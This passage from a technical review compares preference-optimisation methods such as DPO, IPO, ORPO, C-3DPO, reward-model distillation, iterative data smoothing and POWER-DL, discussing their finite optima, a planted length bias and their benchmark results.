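DPO and IPO differ by about 0.2 points or less in every column, well within the margin of error. But in the first two columns, training probably never came near IPO's target. IPO's best settings were τ = 0.005 for the summaries and τ = 0.001 for Arena-Hard, which put the targets at rises of 100 and 500, respectively, in the winner's log-odds. In the Pythia run described earlier, DPO raised the log-odds by about 14 in five to six epochs. Cal-DPO's best setting for Arena-Hard put its targets even further away, at a change of 1,667 in each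 response's log-probability.

At such settings, DPO and IPO have almost the same effect on the log-odds. DPO's best β for Arena-Hard was 0.003, so a rise of 100 in the log-odds gives a margin m of only 0.3. That lowers the gradient weight σ(−m) by 15 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.43. The same rise lowers IPO's gradient by 20 per cent. Training stopped where it did because the epoch ended, not because of the shape of either loss.

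The mathematics runs are a better test because a one-epoch run could plausibly reach IPO's target. IPO's best setting there was τ = 0.05, which puts the target at a rise of 10, but DPO and IPO still tied.

Even this study may understate how well DPO can perform. On Llama 8B, DPO did best at the highest learning rate tested. On Mistral 7B, with the same data, it did best at the lowest, less than a third as high. A wider search might have improved both results. A learning rate copied from one model to another can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The comparison also provides little evidence about longer training, where the lack of a finite optimum should matter more.

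### Losses that determine more of the policy

On Arena-Hard, every pointwise loss scored below every pairwise one. Pointwise losses should have an advantage if underdetermination is the main cause of DPO's problems, because they constrain each labelled response's probability as well as the odds. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B and, for mathematics, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but there was no clear difference with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up some of the model's capacity by moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't help rank the responses.

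In the same study, a supervised term made ORPO considerably worse. ORPO normally includes this term, but the researchers trained models with and without it, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark that uses a judge model, ORPO's length-adjusted win rate was 24.1 per cent without the term and 13.4 per cent with it. DPO's was 23.4 per cent.

The weight of the supervised term may explain part of this. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for DPO with a supervised term on a single pair, using weights from 0.01 to 10. At 0.1 and below, the loss was still lowest wherever the losing response's probability was near zero, as with plain DPO. At 10, the loss favoured policies far from the reference. A weight of 1 gave the intended behaviour in this example, but the right weight for a real dataset may differ.

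Asadi and colleagues had better results with C-3DPO, which penalises changes that make the winner's and loser's probabilities rise or fall together. They trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and compared four versions of the method with DPO on 200 held-out prompts, with Claude as the judge. The two versions with the logarithmic constraint did best. They were also competitive with or better than Cal-DPO, DPO-Positive and the related method SPPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The logarithmic versions beat DPO again on OLMo-13B. In a summarisation test with GPT-J, C-3DPO improved on the baseline at higher sampling temperatures.

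The evidence for C-3DPO is weaker than these results suggest. The researchers used one penalty weight for all four versions, but they don't describe a search over DPO's β, learning rate or number of epochs. Trying four versions also gave the new method more chances to win. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone can move a win rate by several points.

A finite optimum can't explain the gains, because C-3DPO doesn't have one when the labels are hard. Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues report outperforms existing methods, doesn't have one either.

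Asadi and colleagues also observed that raising the winner's probability didn't always produce the best model. The best-performing models usually assigned a higher probability to some unseen answers. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that likelihood displacement is often benign. A remedy that keeps winners likely may therefore prevent some useful changes along with the harmful ones.

### A planted length bias

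Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on deliberately biased preference data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then used it to relabel every pair and later to score the finished policies, so annotators' mistakes couldn't affect the comparison. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61 per cent of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10 per cent more tokens.

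They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The labels still came from the oracle, so the bias came only from the selection of pairs. At 20 per cent, the shorter summary won most pairs in the training set, although the oracle usually preferred longer summaries. A policy trained on such data could easily learn to write summaries that were too short.

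The researchers compared DPO and IPO with four alternatives:

- distillation from one reward model, trained on the same biased pairs
- DPO with a forward KL penalty
- distillation with a forward KL penalty
- distillation from five reward models, also with the penalty

When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, all three methods that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred 70 or 80 per cent of the time, plain distillation did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO. All the methods improved considerably on the supervised starting policy at every level of bias.

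The researchers tuned the baselines fairly thoroughly. They tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 100, and a similar range of τ for IPO, and used a validation set to choose among models during training. The best β depended on the bias, with higher values working better when shorter summaries won more often, so a fixed β would have put DPO at a disadvantage.

The policies were trained for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, or about five passes over the data. That is long enough for the lack of a finite optimum to matter, but choosing a checkpoint by validation should limit its effect. However, all the policies used the same learning rate, and distillation required extra computation to train a reward model.

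### What distillation added

The finite optimum probably wasn't the main reason for distillation's gains. IPO also has a finite target, but it did worse than distillation at nearly every level of bias. DPO with exact forward KL has a finite optimum too, and it showed no benefit over the distillation methods. The penalty slowed the fall in the labelled responses' probabilities and the rise in KL divergence from the reference, but it didn't produce the best summaries.

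Distillation gives each pair its own target, while IPO uses the same target for every pair. Suppose the reward model scores one winner 0.1 above its loser and another winner 3 above. At β = 1, the distillation target multiplies the first winner's odds by 1.1 and the second's by 20. A reward model can also learn from other pairs to score a doubtful winner only slightly above its loser.

The version with five reward models also had the advantage that its designers knew what the bias was. They trained the models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent of the time. When the main dataset favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model gave no improvement.

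A developer who knows about a length bias could also correct it by choosing different training pairs. If the longer summary won 20 per cent of 30,000 pairs, a subset with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners could contain up to 12,000 pairs. DPO on that subset would have been a useful baseline, because it would separate the benefit of knowing the bias from the benefit of distillation. The gains from a single reward model don't depend on knowing the bias, so they are better evidence for distillation.

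Without a planted bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the version with five reward models beat the supervised model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, the version with one in 65.6 per cent and DPO in 64.2 per cent. In direct comparisons with DPO, the version with five reward models won 49.7 per cent and lost 46.9 per cent. A test would need about 5,000 prompts to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The version with one reward model won and lost equally often against DPO.

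### Smoothed labels over repeated passes

Zhu and colleagues tested iterative data smoothing on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. They sampled the training labels from that model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, so some labels contradicted the true rewards, as they would with human annotators.

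With ordinary training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the loss on test data kept falling until it levelled off.

After each epoch, the smoothing moved every label 70 per cent of the way towards the model's prediction. If the model gave the recorded winner a probability of 0.65, the label would fall from 1 to 0.755 and the best margin from infinity to 1.13. If the probability were only 0.35, the label would fall to 0.545 and the best margin to 0.18. A label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs therefore loses most of its influence in the second epoch.

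The next experiment is the best evidence here that smoothing can do more than early stopping. For each method, the researchers trained a policy against the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary reward model had already been stopped at a good point. Even so, the true reward of the policy trained against it began to fall within a few thousand steps, while the true reward of the policy trained against the smoothed model kept growing.

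The size of that advantage may depend on the policy training setup. All the runs used a very weak KL coefficient of 0.001, so at the optimum a reward lead of only 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by e^100. A stronger penalty or a shorter policy run could have reduced the damage from the ordinary reward model, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty.

Smoothing also didn't remove the need for validation. The researchers found it helpful to combine smoothing with early stopping, restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of updated labels could harm the model.

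On a second dataset, of summaries, the ordinary reward model lost much less accuracy with repeated passes. The two methods also differed little in loss, but the policies trained against their reward models had significantly different true rewards. Reward models with similar test scores can therefore produce policies that differ in important ways.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the labels alone and gives less weight to pairs on which the model is uncertain. Its theoretical optimum is better, in that the true rewards are a resting point when data is unlimited. In preliminary experiments on finite data, however, it overfitted and did worse than the original.

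### Sparse comparisons

One remedy, pessimism, lowers the estimated rewards of responses that appear in few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues tried this in their simulation with 10 or 20 arms, and the policy still favoured the wrong arms. They suggest that the unbounded rewards may be the cause. If a single lucky win drives an arm's fitted reward towards infinity, subtracting a finite penalty can't correct it. The penalty could have an effect if the objective had a finite optimum.

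But a finite optimum doesn't make the rare comparisons reliable. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove this by constructing a problem with three responses and a policy whose logits must lie between 0 and 1, which gives every loss they study a finite minimum. DPO, IPO and SimPO each still have a probability of about 10 per cent or more of falling at least 0.15 short of the best possible expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the three-armed bandit, the cause is a poor response that wins its only comparison by chance.

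Training can provably damage a policy that is already good. In one problem with three possible responses, the reference policy is the best the logits allow, but a rare comparison ranks the best response below another. With probability at least 10 per cent, DPO then lowers the expected reward by more than 0.1. Adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't prevent this.

Their remedy, POWER-DL, combines a reward objective with weighted entropy,

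−Σ w(y)π(y) ln π(y),

where w(y) is a weight for each response. If the weights are positive and the rewards are fixed and finite, this term keeps every response's probability above zero at the optimum. The method also guards against errors in the learned reward and updates the labels during training, so that pairs with untrustworthy labels have less and less effect.

Rashidinejad and Tian compared POWER-DL with DPO and SimPO in four setups that vary the amount of data and how far the data departs from the initial model's own responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The first two result columns show percentage-point gains over DPO. The last column shows the change from the initial model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

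| Setup | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO / POWER-DL | Arena-Hard: SimPO / POWER-DL | GSM8K: DPO / POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 base | +6.8 / +13.0 | +3.7 / +11.5 | −4.6 / −0.6 |
| HelpSteer2 instruct | +2.3 / +6.3 | +3.0 / +5.2 | +1.1 / +1.0 |
| Zephyr base | +1.9 / +4.5 | +3.1 / +4.0 | +5.5 / +7.1 |
| Zephyr instruct | −1.0 / +4.8 | −11.6 / +3.1 | +0.4 / +0.9 |

The gains over DPO on Arena-Hard, which range from 3.1 to 11.5 points, are larger than the 2.5-point spread among the four pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned on Llama 8B. POWER-DL also avoided most of DPO's drop in mathematics performance in the first setup.

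These gains don't show how much a finite optimum contributes, because POWER-DL changes the regulariser, the treatment of uncertain rewards and the labels all at once. In the setup with the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO, whose loss has no finite optimum, achieved about half of that gain.
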